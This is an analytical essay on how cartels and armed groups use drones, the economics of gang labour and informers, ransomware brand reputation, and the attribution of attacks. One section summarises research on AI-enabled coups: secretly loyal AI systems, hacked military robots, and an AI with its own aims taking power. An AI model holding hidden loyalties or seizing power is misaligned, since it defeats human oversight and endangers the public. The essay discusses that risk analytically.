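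Drones are one part of a wider turn to explosives, and groups that want to frighten a town have had other cheap ways to do it for some time. McDermott and Bonello (2026) treat drones and home-made bombs as a single problem in *Organized Crime Adopts the Latest Technologies in the Drone-IED Arms Race*, a discussion for the research organisation InSight Crime. At the end of August 2026, a car bomb outside a police station in the Mexican state of Zacatecas injured 11 people and damaged more than 60 homes. Zacatecas had already recorded 23 attacks with explosives that year, six of them using cars or motorcycles, according to Associated Press' *Mexican drug cartels are increasingly using bomb-laden drones and improvised explosive devices* (2026).

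### Guns still kill far more people

NCITE found that 27 of the 221 drone incidents it recorded in Mexico killed a total of 77 people. Mexico officially recorded well over 100,000 murders in the same five years, most of them shootings. Even if NCITE missed nine out of ten drone deaths, drones would account for less than 1 percent of those murders. CSIS reports that firearms also kill far more people than drones in Colombia, where ACLED attributed at least 11 deaths to drones in the first five months of 2025. UNMAS warns that Colombia keeps no official count of the civilians that drones kill or injure, so the true number may be higher.

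Haiti's government ran the deadliest drone campaign that Amaya describes. Human Rights Watch counted at least 1,243 people killed in 141 drone operations by the country's security forces between March 2025 and January 2026. That is nearly nine deaths per operation, compared with about one death for every three incidents in Mexico. The comparison is rough because an operation may include several strikes, but it suggests that small drones can kill on a large scale, and that Mexico's criminal groups have so far mostly used them in other ways.

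Armed groups mostly use drones to frighten people and drive them from their homes. According to Small Wars Journal, cartels most often aim armed drones at civilians, community defence forces and rivals, though attacks on police and soldiers seem to be rising. Some 600 residents reportedly left the town of Nuevo Caracol, in Guerrero, in 2023 amid constant drone attacks. More than 54,000 people fled their homes in Colombia's Catatumbo region during an offensive by the National Liberation Army (ELN), a guerrilla group. CSIS thinks drones played a significant part, but the ELN also fought with guns.

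A gang can't collect 200 a month from a shopkeeper who has left town, but driving residents out makes sense for groups that earn their money elsewhere. UNMAS argues that this is true of armed groups in Colombia, which it says use drones to control routes for drug trafficking and illegal mining and are not trying to defeat the state's forces. In places like these, cheaper force may help a group clear territory without bringing it closer to taxing or governing people.

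### What Ukrainian drone operators thought

*Crime by Drone* (Ginn and Goodwin, 2025) describes an exercise in which the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research organisation, asked serving Ukrainian drone pilots and other practitioners how criminals might use lessons from the war. The researchers presented the Ukrainians with hypothetical crimes, including smuggling and a targeted killing, and used a fixed set of questions to ask what would make each crime possible, what would limit it, how criminals might adapt and where the police could intervene. They wanted judgements about plausibility rather than instructions for committing the crimes.

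The Ukrainians emphasised the role of people in their answers. Drones depend on pilots, engineers, workshops, parts suppliers and people who can modify software, as well as spotters and coordinators on the ground. These people also need to be organised, because an expert pilot is not much use without a group that can gather information and plan. Ginn and Goodwin conclude that human expertise remains the core of the capability and the best place for the police to intervene.

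Ginn and Goodwin think gangs still use hitmen because hiring a gunman may be cheaper than using a drone. An accurate drone strike on a particular person requires detailed reconnaissance, as well as skilled pilots, software that can find the target, or both. Ginn and Goodwin expect gangs to save drones for people a gunman can't reach, such as well-guarded politicians, or for occasions when the gangs want to advertise their power. They think criminals will mostly use drones for smuggling and surveillance.

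The Ukrainians' cost estimates for a targeted killing varied widely, especially because of the people it would require. They also thought that criminals would currently be at a disadvantage if they used software that tracks targets by itself, because it costs more, is hard to get and is unreliable. They said all three obstacles are shrinking.

Ginn and Goodwin acknowledge that their experts know the war in Ukraine, not the criminal underworld, and that other places may differ. Soldiers whose enemy is constantly trying to jam and shoot down their drones may overestimate the skill that a gang needs. According to UNMAS, the only defence against drones in many parts of Colombia is to listen for the buzzing and run. Terrorising a village takes much less skill than killing one well-guarded person, which requires an expert crew. That may be why criminal groups have terrorised villages much more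 often.

Equipment can be expensive too. A member of a Sinaloa Cartel faction was photographed carrying a drone jammer that retails for about $100,000. A rival's cheap drones can force a group to buy expensive defences.

### Piloted drones, with few signs of autonomy

As of late 2026, the reviews of criminal drone use in Latin America describe piloted drones almost exclusively. UNMAS says the technology used by Colombia's armed groups is "mainly remote operated" and mentions autonomous capabilities only as a future concern. Small Wars Journal's summary of the NCITE report describes small commercial drones that drop grenades and other explosives, and some newer models that explode on contact. Neither source documents a criminal group using a weapon that chose its own target.

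Several terms in the coverage make autonomy sound closer than it is. InSight Crime has reported "swarm" attacks in Catatumbo, but several pilots can attack together, and nothing in that report indicates that the drones coordinated themselves. "Kamikaze" drones, which explode when they hit something, usually have a pilot too. Experts told CNN that they knew of no organised crime group in the region using them. But CSIS describes an April 2025 video that appears to show the Jalisco New Generation Cartel (CJNG) using one, unsuccessfully, and according to the NCITE report the same cartel has adopted them. Even if CSIS and NCITE are right, a person was steering. Writers on drones also use "autonomy" to mean flight time, as when UNMAS gives the "autonomy" of the drones in Colombia as 22 to 60 minutes.

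Armies are further ahead with autonomous weapons. Ukrainian forces have used drones with software that can identify and attack targets independently, according to Ginn and Goodwin. In 2025, Colombia's government presented an attack drone with an autonomous mode, though "autonomous" may describe how it flies and not how it selects targets.

The absence of documented cases is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone on the ground can't tell whether a person or a program aimed a drone, and investigators may recover only fragments. UNMAS notes that civilians can't even reliably tell an armed drone from one that is only watching. A few autonomous strikes could have gone unrecognised. A large number would be harder to miss, since groups like the CJNG advertise their drone units and post videos of their attacks.

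### Is the skill barrier falling?

Criminals have copied armies quickly, which is some evidence that autonomy will spread quickly too. Drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable are a recent innovation of the war in Ukraine, and Mexican criminals had some by October 2025. Online marketplaces sell the main components cheaply. Civilian skill is growing as well. UNMAS reports that the number of registered drone pilots in Colombia rose from 12 in 2023 to 4,497 in 2025. Some of that increase must come from existing pilots registering, but many more Colombians can clearly fly a drone than a few years ago. Ginn compares the drone with the Kalashnikov, another cheap and lethal weapon that spread almost everywhere.

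If software can replace a crew's most highly trained member, a group no longer has to find, pay and trust that person. The gap between the skilled crew and the small crew in the invented table would then close quickly. The armies now developing the software would have paid for most of the research.

The case for caution is that criminal groups still seem short of skilled people. Reports in October 2025 described a Mexican cartel member who joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly drones, which he probably wouldn't have done if he could easily have learned at home. Mexican groups have sought out former Colombian soldiers for their knowledge of explosives, and Colombia's armed groups have recruited former guerrillas for the same reason. But one trained member can teach others, so the shortage may not last.

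Software that steers also does only one of the jobs that the Ukrainians listed. Somebody still has to maintain the machines, find out where the victim will be, and decide who the victim is, which in the gang's case means knowing that the woman in the hardware shop hasn't paid. I think the main disagreement is over how many of these jobs autonomy replaces. Replacing only the pilot removes a modest part of the cost of violence, but replacing the people who watch and plan as well removes most of the wage bill. The exercise suggests that criminals today are closer to replacing only the pilot, but it can't show how long that will last.

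Most identified users of armed drones are large organisations that already had money, fighters and territory, such as the CJNG, the ELN and Rio's Comando Vermelho. Drones have made these groups more dangerous, but these cases do not yet show that drones can do the same for people with little money and no army. NCITE could not identify the group responsible for 136 of its 221 incidents, however, so small new groups may have carried out some of them. If autonomy were removing the need for skilled people, groups with few members and no veterans should begin to carry out attacks, and the fees that experienced pilots and gunmen can charge should start to fall.

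## Recruits, loyalty and informers

An armed group has to do more than pay its gunmen. It must also find them, keep them from joining rivals, replace those who die or go to prison, and make sure they never talk to the police. Autonomous weapons could remove some of this trouble, which is a better reason to worry about them than the falling price of drones. But rulers also depend on people who may refuse orders, quit or talk, so the weapons could help them too.

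### Why every employee is a possible witness

The economist Peter Reuter found many small, short-lived businesses in New York's illegal markets, and he thought illegality itself kept them small. In his 1985 National Institute of Justice essay, *The Organization of Illegal Markets*, he argues that police rank the people in an illegal trade by importance, and that someone low down can usually stay out of prison by informing on someone higher up. Everyone in the trade knows this. An employee knows about past deals and sometimes the next one, so he is a serious danger to his boss.

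Every remedy has a drawback for the boss. He can tell his employees very little, and Reuter notes that the people who dilute heroin for a wholesaler may not know his real name, but a business is hard to run that way. He can pay above the market wage so that they want to keep their jobs, but that raises his wage bill. He can frighten them, but then he has to hire toughs, and his staff will want extra pay for the risk that he punishes the wrong person. He can hire relatives, but he has a limited number of them. Even violent men find it hard to punish employees. In the 1960s a bug in the office of Angelo de Carlo, a New Jersey mafioso, recorded him saying he suspected the manager of one of his illegal lotteries of cheating him. He tried repeatedly to find out whether this was true, but never punished the man.

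Employees can also inform on each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each person wants 10,000 a year plus 100 for every colleague who could inform on them. In a group of 10, each person costs 10,900. In a group of 100 where everybody knows everybody, each costs 19,900, so the total wage bill is about 18 times as large. Splitting the 100 into ten equal cells that know nothing of each other would bring the cost back to 10,900 each, but someone would then have to coordinate the cells.

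Reuter claimed only that illegal firms are smaller than they would be if they were legal, and some are still very large. El Financiero's *Bajo las órdenes del '03'* (2026) reports that, according to the US government, the Jalisco cartel (CJNG) has at least 20,000 members, which makes it comparable in size to Paraguay's army. One likely reason is that informers are less of a threat where the police rarely secure convictions, so a cartel can employ thousands of people who might inform on it. The mathematician Rafael Prieto-Curiel, who used to work for Mexico City's police, told Zissis in *The Math Behind Cartel Recruitment in Mexico* that almost nobody responsible for the capital's roughly 600 homicides in 2024 had faced punishment.

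### How many people Mexico's cartels need

Nobody has a list of cartel members, so Prieto-Curiel, Campedelli and Hope (2023), in *Reducing cartel recruitment is the only way to lower violence in Mexico*, tried to infer the number from the people cartels lose. Their study, which appeared in the journal Science, covers 150 groups that Mexican researchers had identified from newspapers and blogs. Each group's size changes according to one equation:

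dCᵢ/dt = ρCᵢ − ηCᵢ/C − θ Σⱼ CᵢCⱼSᵢⱼ − ωCᵢ²

Here Cᵢ is the size of one cartel and C is the size of all of them together. The four terms work as follows:

- Recruitment (ρCᵢ) grows with the cartel. The best fit was about 2.5 recruits a week for every 1,000 members.
- Arrests (ηCᵢ/C) take a fixed number of people each week, about 110, and each cartel loses its share of them.
- Killings (θ Σⱼ CᵢCⱼSᵢⱼ) rise with the size of both rivals. Sᵢⱼ is larger if they fight in many states and smaller if the cartel has many alliances.
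- Dropouts (ωCᵢ²) matter only in large groups, which find it harder to hold together.

The researchers then looked for values that reproduced Mexico's actual losses. They had official figures for murders, missing people and imprisonments, but these don't show who belonged to a cartel. So they assumed that members made up 10 percent of the dead and missing and 5 percent of the people sent to prison.

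On these assumptions, cartels grew from 115,000 members in 2012 to 175,000 (range 160,000 to 185,000) in 2022. A single company of that size would be Mexico's fifth-largest employer. In 2021 they recruited 19,300 people and lost 6,500 to killings and 5,700 to prison.

In 2021, cartels lost about 235 people a week, so they needed about 235 recruits a week to keep their numbers steady. They recruited about 370 a week, or 19,300 over the year, and grew by some 7,000 members. These figures don't support the best-known result, given in the abstract reproduced by the Complexity Science Hub, that cartels must recruit 350 to 370 people a week to avoid collapse.

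The total is even less certain. President López Obrador rejected it, though Mexico News Daily reports that he gave no conclusive evidence. Caulkins, Kilmer and Reuter (2023) made a better criticism in the same issue of Science: the estimate depends on the 10 and 5 percent shares, which the researchers had barely justified. If both shares were twice as high, every cartel could be twice as large, with twice as many weekly recruits, and the model would fit about as well. The published range looks narrow mainly because the researchers varied their assumptions by only about a fifth.

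Rojas (2023), in *Reducing cartel recruitment and upholding the rule of law*, added that researchers can't use the losses to separate a cartel's size from its recruitment rate, since 1 percent of 100,000 people is as many recruits as 2 percent of 50,000. Rojas also objected to the study's title. In the researchers' own projections, cartel deaths rise 40 percent by 2027 if nothing changes and 8 percent if arrests double, but fall 25 percent if recruitment halves. Doubling arrests helps a good deal compared with changing nothing, and a government could do that while also reducing recruitment.

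Even allowing for these objections, the rough picture is that Mexico's cartels lose many people every year, probably thousands, and replace them. *Why Locking Up Cartel Members Does not Work* (Prieto-Curiel, 2025) builds on the 2023 estimates with a new model that follows each member from recruitment onwards. In that model, out of every 100 recruits, 41 die violently, 34 go to prison and 25 retire without going to prison. Members who go to prison do so almost ten years after joining, on average, by which time they know a lot about the cartel.

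A lack of recruits may not limit the cartels. Caulkins and colleagues knew of no case in which criminals had left a very profitable drug market alone because they couldn't find enough workers. They calculated that a 1 percent rise in American retail drug prices could pay for a raise of more than $8,500 a year for each of 175,000 cartel members. They did know of shortages of particular skills. Around 2000, for example, the loss of a few major LSD producers left too few chemists. Ordinary gunmen are easy to replace, so a cartel that buys machines is more likely to want to save money, gain skills or avoid informers than to make up for a shortage of men.

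### What 30 machines would replace

In February 2026 Mexican soldiers killed the CJNG's leader, Nemesio Oseguera, known as El Mencho, and reportedly found a payroll ledger in his cabin. According to Zissis, lookouts earned about $140 a week and gunmen about $225, when the minimum wage was about $90. At those rates, a group of 100 people with 30 gunmen would pay the gunmen $351,000 a year. If the other 70 all earned a lookout's wage, they would cost about $510,000 a year.

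If the group replaced all 30 gunmen with autonomous weapons and hired five technicians at twice a gunman's pay, the technicians would cost $117,000. The group would save $234,000, or 27 percent of its payroll, before paying for any machines. The true percentage would be smaller because bosses earn far more than lookouts, which makes the payroll larger.

With autonomous weapons, the group would also no longer have to worry about gunmen's scruples and ambitions. A gunman may refuse to shoot someone he grew up with, sell his services to a rival, or decide he should be in charge. An autonomous weapon does none of this, but whoever controls its software controls the weapon, so one disloyal technician could do as much harm as a mutiny of gunmen.

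The effect on testimony depends on what the police want to prove. Suppose 40 of the original 100 people could describe the group's killings: the 30 gunmen, plus ten bosses and lookouts who ordered the attacks or found the victims. After the change, 15 could, counting the technicians. If everyone has a 2 percent chance of talking in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one person talks is 1 − 0.98ⁿ for n people:

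| Crime | Possible witnesses before | Possible witnesses after | Chance that someone talks, before | Chance that someone talks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the group's crimes | 100 | 75 | 87% | 78% |
| The killings | 40 | 15 | 55% | 26% |

So the risk that someone will testify about a murder halves, while the risk that someone will testify about some crime barely changes. These figures probably overstate how much the machines reduce these risks. A gunman may know only about his own killings, but a technician who services every weapon could know about all of them. People also don't decide independently whether to inform, because one man's confession gives his colleagues a reason to make a deal before he names them. Sicilian prosecutors later relied heavily on mafiosi who cooperated.

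The 70 people who remain do the work that brings in money. Suppliers bring the parts, lookouts watch the street, and a negotiator deals with the rival gang. A collector still visits the hardware shop each month and has to know whether its owner has paid. The owner and the other 49 shopkeepers who pay are also witnesses, and the group can't replace them with machines because it doesn't employ them.

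A group that only wanted to kill could dismiss the collectors and negotiators and keep the 15 people who know about the killings. By Reuter's logic, its members would then demand less pay for the risk of betrayal, and the police would find it much harder to infiltrate. Autonomous weapons help this kind of group most, but it would lose its income from the shops and need a rich backer, a cause, or customers who pay for murders.

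### A ruler without soldiers

A president can keep an army openly, but has to worry that soldiers will refuse an order. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove this worry, and that the biggest danger comes from heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies.

Davidson and colleagues start from the fact that even dictators need many people to cooperate. Soldiers fight for them, officials carry out their orders, and workers keep the economy running. Any of them can refuse, and soldiers have often refused to join coups. Davidson and colleagues then suppose that AI surpasses the best human experts at skills such as strategy, hacking and weapons design, and that robots can do a soldier's job. A ruler could then replace the people who might refuse.

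Robots that replace soldiers could end up obeying one person or a small group. A head of state might demand that military robots follow presidential orders, and when a crisis comes, nobody may have settled what the robots should do if those orders break the law. The head of an AI company might secretly train a system to serve him and to pass that loyalty on to the systems it helps build, some of which the army eventually buys. Or a few people might keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan a takeover or hack the army's machines.

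Coup plotters wouldn't need to control the whole army. Davidson and colleagues point out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening. After a coup, strikes would lose much of their force because machines could do the strikers' work, and the new ruler could replace even the allies who had helped.

The argument needs several things to happen together. Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that it required AI far more capable than anything then available, and that secret loyalties planted with the methods of the time were basic and easy to discover. Armies would test the machines and face pressure to make them obey the law. Robot soldiers that reliably refused illegal orders would make a coup harder than it is with human troops. Several competing companies with similar systems could also check one another's work. Davidson and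 colleagues expect the number of leading companies to shrink, but admit that cheaper ways of catching up could increase it.

Another objection is that the plotter has to trust the AI. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that someone using AI to seize power can't easily also use people to keep the AI under control. An AI system with aims of its own could then take power for itself. Davidson and colleagues accept that this could happen, and add that the plotter might not realise it until after the coup. This gives a careful plotter a reason to hold back, but overconfident people have attempted many coups.

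Until robots can repair and supply each other, the ruler will need technicians, just as the gang does. A few hundred people who keep the machines running could still refuse to cooperate. But they would be easier to watch and reward than an army of conscripts, so they would be a much weaker check on the ruler than the army is now.

### Who gains more from needing fewer people

Both states and gangs can save on labour, but the state has advantages. It can advertise for technicians, train them in public and sue a supplier who cheats it. A gang has to pay each technician for the risk of going to prison or being informed on by a colleague. The state also already has tax offices and courts, whereas a gang that replaces its gunmen still needs people to collect money and settle disputes.

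Autonomous weapons give gangs a special advantage because they leave far fewer witnesses to the gangs' murders. This advantage matters most where police and prosecutors use witnesses well, which tends to be where gangs have the least room to rule. It matters less in much of Mexico, where most killers already go free and gunmen are cheap.

On balance, weapons that save labour probably favour incumbents, at least in states that function well. The incumbents who gain are those who command the machines, and they may use them in a coup against the constitution that gave them that command. Such a coup would put the state's monopoly on coercion in fewer hands, but wouldn't erode it.

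The state and armed groups are more evenly matched where the state can't pay its own people well. El Imparcial's *CJNG pagaba 16 mil pesos al mes a pistoleros* (2026) reports that the cartel paid gunmen 16,000 pesos a month, while about 134,000 state and municipal police officers in Mexico earn less than 15,000, according to official figures. A town that can't match a gunman's wage would struggle to keep a good technician, whom the cartel could hire for a little more.

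## Untraceable attacks and the need for a reputation

A gang that replaces its gunmen with machines leaves fewer people who can testify about its murders. Anonymity suits an assassin, but it suits an extortion gang less well, because the people who pay have to know whom they are paying and what will happen if they stop. If a drone burns down a shop and nobody can tell who sent it, the police can't identify the gang, but neither can the neighbours it wants to frighten into paying.

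### What a shopkeeper would pay

Suppose a fire would cost the owner of the hardware shop 200,000. She thinks the chance of a fire this year is 10 percent if she refuses to pay and 1 percent if she pays. Paying cuts her expected loss from 20,000 to 2,000, so it is worth up to 18,000 a year to her:

most she would pay = loss × (risk if she refuses − risk if she pays)

The shop owner might pay somewhat more to avoid ruin, as people do when they buy insurance. But a gang can't raise the payment just by setting more fires. If she thinks her shop is as likely to burn whether or not she pays, paying is worth nothing to her, however frightened she is.

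Now suppose five groups are setting fires, she can't tell them apart, and each accounts for a fifth of the risk that payment could remove. Paying one of them is worth 3,600 to her. The five could collect 18,000 in total only if she could find and pay them all. Anyone can also send her a threat. If 15 impostors do so, only a quarter of the demands she receives come from groups that are setting fires, and paying one at random is worth 900.

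| Who demands money | Average fall in risk from one payment | Worth at most |
|---|---|---|
| One group she can identify | 9 points | 18,000 |
| Five groups she can't tell apart | 1.8 points | 3,600 |
| The same five and 15 impostors | 0.45 points | 900 |

A gang that charges her 200 a month, or 2,400 a year, could expect her to pay in the first two cases but not the third.

A shopkeeper facing extortion can normally learn from her neighbours' experience. If shops that refuse to pay are burned and shops that pay are not, she can see that the gang keeps its word. But when nobody knows who sets the fires, a fire at a paying shop could mean that the gang cheated, that another gang did it, or that the wiring was faulty. The mafiosi Gambetta studied needed a reputation for much the same reason.

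However, the police need far stronger evidence than a shopkeeper does, because they have to convince a court and she only has to be fairly sure. This difference helped the Sicilian field guards whose careers began when people believed they had committed a murder. Keeping a reputation is much harder when even the customers don't know who you are, and the best evidence that it is possible comes from ransomware.

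### Ransomware gangs and their names

Ransomware is software that scrambles a victim's files until the attacker supplies a key. Many gangs also steal copies of the files and threaten to publish them. The members stay hidden, but the gang has a brand name. *Measuring Offensive Cyber Effects with Brand Monitoring*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, explains that the name matters because the gang relies on its reputation, which every negotiation tests. Victims must believe that paying will bring back their data, members must believe that the gang is worth their time, and customers must believe that it won't expose them.

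LockBit, for a time the most harmful of these gangs, shows that someone can build a valuable reputation while keeping his identity secret. Its administrator, known online as LockBitSupp, supplied the software to hackers called affiliates, who carried out the attacks. He valued his secrecy so much that he offered $10 million to anyone who could reveal his identity. The National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* reports that affiliates built more than 7,000 attacks between June 2022 and February 2024, and that at least 2,110 victims negotiated with them. The Stack reports that US officials put the gang's ransoms at over $500 million.

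The decryption key makes it easier for ransomware attackers to build a reputation. An impostor who didn't scramble the files normally can't unscramble them, and a victim who pays soon finds out whether the key works. A shopkeeper who pays to prevent arson and then has a year without fires has no such proof that the money went to the real attacker.

Even with this advantage, LockBit's promises were often false. After an affiliate attacked a children's hospital in December 2022, LockBitSupp apologised, gave the hospital a free key and announced that the affiliate had broken the rules and been expelled. The National Crime Agency found that the affiliate stayed active until February 2024, building 127 more attacks and collecting several ransoms. Some victims paid for keys that didn't work. Others paid LockBit to delete stolen data, which it didn't routinely do. Victims could test a key but couldn't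 check a deletion, so the gang could cheat on deletions without damaging its reputation.

### How police attacked LockBit's name

In February 2024 Britain's National Crime Agency announced that it and its foreign partners had infiltrated LockBit and taken over its systems, including the site where it published stolen data. In May they identified LockBitSupp as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian national. Britain, the United States and Australia imposed sanctions on him, and the United States offered up to $10 million for information leading to his arrest or conviction.

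By then the number of active affiliates had fallen from 194 to 69, and monthly LockBit attacks in Britain had fallen by 73 percent. The gang padded its new site with old victims and with attacks that used other gangs' software. These figures come from the agency that ran the operation, which had an incentive to present it as a success, but outside researchers reached a similar view. Trend Micro, a security company, thought exposing affiliates and victims had probably damaged trust among criminals. Duo reports that the company's researchers thought attacking LockBit's business model was more effective than a purely technical takedown would have been.

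Police can ruin a pseudonym's reputation, but hackers can start again under another. According to Computer Weekly, affiliates moved to other gangs or set up on their own after the operation, and a year later one of the people behind it said the ransomware threat had levelled off but not decreased.

The share of ransomware victims who pay has fallen sharply. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* cites figures from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, showing that 79 percent paid in 2022, 72 percent in 2023, about 64 percent in 2024 and about 29 percent in 2025. The gangs' income fell much less, from $892 million in 2024 to about $820 million in 2025, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. Chainalysis expected the 2025 figure to reach $900 million as it traced more payments. Claimed attacks rose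 by 50 percent, so if all these figures describe the same set of victims, about a third fewer paid in 2025 than in 2024. But the median payment rose by 368 percent to nearly $60,000.

Coveware, a company that helps victims respond to attacks, found a much gentler decline in the share of victims who paid than Chainalysis did. ThaiCERT's *New data shows organisations worldwide are refusing to pay ransomware demands* (2025) reports that 28 percent of victims in Coveware's data paid in early 2024 and 23 percent in the third quarter of 2025. Some of the steep fall in Chainalysis's figures may therefore come from how it counts victims. Gangs that repost old victims, as LockBit did, inflate the number who seem to have refused to pay, so the fall may overstate how much trust victims lost in the gangs after LockBit's exposure.

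Coveware credits better defences and police advice not to pay. In the shopkeeper's sum, a company with good defences has less to lose by refusing. But *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey by the security company Sophos, reports an average recovery cost of $1.7 million before any ransom. A key that saved 4 percent of that would be worth more than the median payment. The comparison is rough, because a few very costly attacks can raise an average while hardly affecting a median. Still, it suggests that many victims who refuse either expect the key to save them very little or object to paying criminals at all.

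### What ransomware gangs don't sell

A company that pays a ransomware gang is buying back something the gang has already taken, so the payment is more like a kidnapping ransom than a tax. The gang can't promise that other gangs will stay away, doesn't settle disputes between its victims, and holds no territory. LockBit's affiliates attacked more companies in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and China than anywhere else, but they didn't govern anyone in those countries.

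The income isn't steady for most of the people involved. Of LockBit's 194 affiliates, 75 never negotiated with a victim, and another 39 negotiated but apparently never received a ransom. That leaves 80, or about 41 percent, who were probably paid at least once.

A gang could use an anonymous drone to demand money in the same way, and some victims might pay. But it would struggle to sell protection, because a shopkeeper who has been robbed has to be able to find her protector, and if she can find him, the police probably can too.

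### Why armed groups sign their attacks, or don't

Armed political groups have the same problem. In theory they attack to make demands, which nobody can meet without knowing who made them. But Abrahms and Conrad (2016) calculated in *The Strategic Logic of Credit Claiming* that groups claimed only about one in seven terrorist attacks between 1970 and 2011. The rate fell from 61 percent in the 1970s to 12.4 percent from 1998 to 2011 (American University, 2014). Small Wars Journal's *Claimed or Unclaimed* (2026) puts it between 8 and 13 percent a year from 2018 to 2022, before the war that followed Hamas's attack on Israel in October 2023 pushed it up.

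Abrahms and Conrad think leaders stay silent about attacks that would cost them support, especially when undisciplined fighters have killed civilians. Among about 22,000 attacks, groups claimed 16 percent of those on military and government targets and 12 percent of those on civilians. After controlling for deaths, tactics, state repression and the number of rival groups, groups were 29 percent less likely to claim an attack on civilians. From 2001 to 2011, the Taliban claimed 42 percent of their attacks on military and government targets and 27 percent of those on civilians. They denied attacking a Red Cross office in Jalalabad, but claimed some of an allied group's attacks on Afghan and NATO bases.

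The low rate of claims is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that coercion needs a known author, because groups that stay silent are often identified anyway. *When to take credit for terrorism* (Kearns, 2019) looked at attacks in 160 countries between 1998 and 2016 and found that about half of the unclaimed ones were still attributed to a specific group. Combined with Abrahms and Conrad's figure of one in seven attacks claimed, that would mean roughly four in seven have a named author, though the two studies cover different years. Groups can also claim attacks privately. If a commander phones a mayor after a bombing, the mayor knows who did it, but a database of public claims would record the attack as unclaimed.

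Groups with a concrete demand may claim more of their attacks. According to Small Wars Journal, two separatist groups, the Baloch Liberation Front and the Baloch Liberation Army, claimed 95 and 86 percent of theirs. But they are among the most prolific claimants in the world, and ethnonationalist groups as a whole claimed only 20 percent. The evidence on rivalry is also mixed. Kearns found that competition between groups makes claims more likely, while Abrahms and Conrad found that the result depends on how they measure competition.

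Groups also lie about who carried out attacks. American University describes research that identifies four kinds of lie: claiming someone else's attack, committing an attack and blaming a rival, blaming a rival for a third party's attack, and keeping quiet. Small Wars Journal argues that prompt claims are hard to fake because the real attacker can speak first. That advantage would shrink if no evidence emerged to contradict a liar. An untraceable weapon would therefore let a weak group gain a reputation by claiming other people's attacks, and would make it harder for a strong group to prove that it carried out its own.

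A true claim of responsibility is also risky because the government learns whom to hunt. Avdan, Hoffman and Onder propose in *Credit Claiming in the Age of Publicity and Surveillance* that groups that frequently claim attacks will survive for less time, especially in states with advanced communications networks.

### Hiding behind a more notorious gang

A state that can't always tell who attacked it can still deter attacks. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models this with cyberattacks in mind. Several potential attackers each decide whether to attack one defender. The defender sees an imperfect signal of whether an attack happened and who did it, then decides whether to retaliate. It wants to punish the guilty party but is worse off if it punishes anyone else.

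It can go wrong in three ways, all of which have happened:

- It misses an attack. For more than a year Iran blamed faulty parts, incompetence or domestic sabotage for failures at its Natanz nuclear plant, when a computer worm called Stuxnet was causing them.
- It blames the wrong attacker. In 1998 the United States suspected Iraq of breaking into military computers and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The hackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.
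- It sees an attack that never happened. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian intrusion that turned out to be a simulation ordered by the party's Michigan branch.

The model's main result is that when one group attacks more, the others are less likely to be punished. Suppose two gangs, the Reds and the Blues, each carry out five attacks a year in a city. The attacks look the same, so the police think there is a 50 percent chance that the Blues did any one of them. They raid a gang only when they are at least 40 percent sure it is responsible. If the Reds triple their attacks to 15, the chance that the Blues did any one attack falls to 25 percent, and the police stop raiding the Blues. The Blues can now nearly double their attacks before the police are 40 percent sure again (10 out of 25).

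Always punishing the most likely culprit therefore lets everyone else attack without being punished. Wolitzky told MIT News that an American habit of blaming Russia and China would give "North Korea and Iran impunity". Baliga and colleagues recommend concentrating on the attackers that punishment is most likely to deter, who may not be the most aggressive. They also show that better detection can weaken deterrence if the defender notices more attacks but can't identify who did them, or waits for too much certainty before acting.

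In the model, attackers benefit from the attack itself. That fits a spy or a killer, but an extortionist benefits only if people know who did it. The shopkeepers in the Reds' and Blues' city reason as the police do, so they blame most fires on the Reds. The Blues escape the raids, but their fires mostly add to the Reds' reputation, and a shopkeeper who has money for only one gang will give it to the Reds. Anonymous weapons could therefore help the groups that are already most feared.

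### Can cheap threats be more believable?

Analysts of war have usually thought that a threat is more convincing when it is expensive to make. A government that was bluffing, for example, probably wouldn't pay to send troops to a border. The political scientist Amy Zegart argues in *Cheap fights, credible threats* that armed drones could make threats more convincing because they are cheap to use. In a long conflict, the target mainly wonders whether the attacker will keep going. An attacker that loses no soldiers and spends little can keep going for years, so its threat to do so is easier to believe.

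Zegart surveyed 259 experienced foreign officers who were taking courses at two American military colleges between 2015 and 2017, and found that they considered costly signals less convincing than theorists assume. However, they gave their answers in a questionnaire rather than while facing a real threat. According to Stanford News' *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds*, the research concerns future drones resembling unmanned fighter jets, used by states against opponents who have none, so it does not cover small quadcopters. GovAI's *Autonomous Weapons And Coercive Threats* similarly concludes that autonomous weapons would help a strong state threaten a weak one but make little difference between equals.

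Part of the argument carries over to gangs. A shopkeeper who pays a gang 2,400 a year might doubt that it would spend 51,000, the cost of the hired gunman in the earlier invented example, to punish her for stopping. The gang would spend it only to keep the other shops paying. Counting one year of payments, the attack is worthwhile only if it stops at least 22 shops from refusing. At 30,000, the cost of the autonomous weapon in that example, 13 shops are enough. So a gang that taxes a street of 15 shops could credibly threaten them with the cheaper weapon but not with the gunman, provided that all 15 know who carried out the attack.

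The gang also has to convince the people it threatens that paying will keep them safe. The Atlantic Council's *Grieco in International Politics* (2021) summarises an article in which Grieco and Hutto argue that drones are good at hurting terrorists but poor at coercing them. One reason is that a state has trouble promising restraint when it can watch people constantly and strike them at little risk. People who could be killed at any moment, whatever they do, have little reason to change their behaviour.

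Haiti's government had a similar problem. On 23 September 2025, explosions killed at least 13 people, eight of them children, at a birthday gathering in Cité Soleil, a poor district of the capital. Ginn and Goodwin report that two days later officials still hadn't explained the explosions, and observers were asking whether the prime minister, the ruling council, private contractors or the police would take responsibility. Ginn and Goodwin think each unclaimed strike that hurt civilians strengthened the gangs' rule. They don't measure local opinion, but residents who didn't know who had ordered the strike could hardly know how to avoid another.

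### How untraceable are drones?

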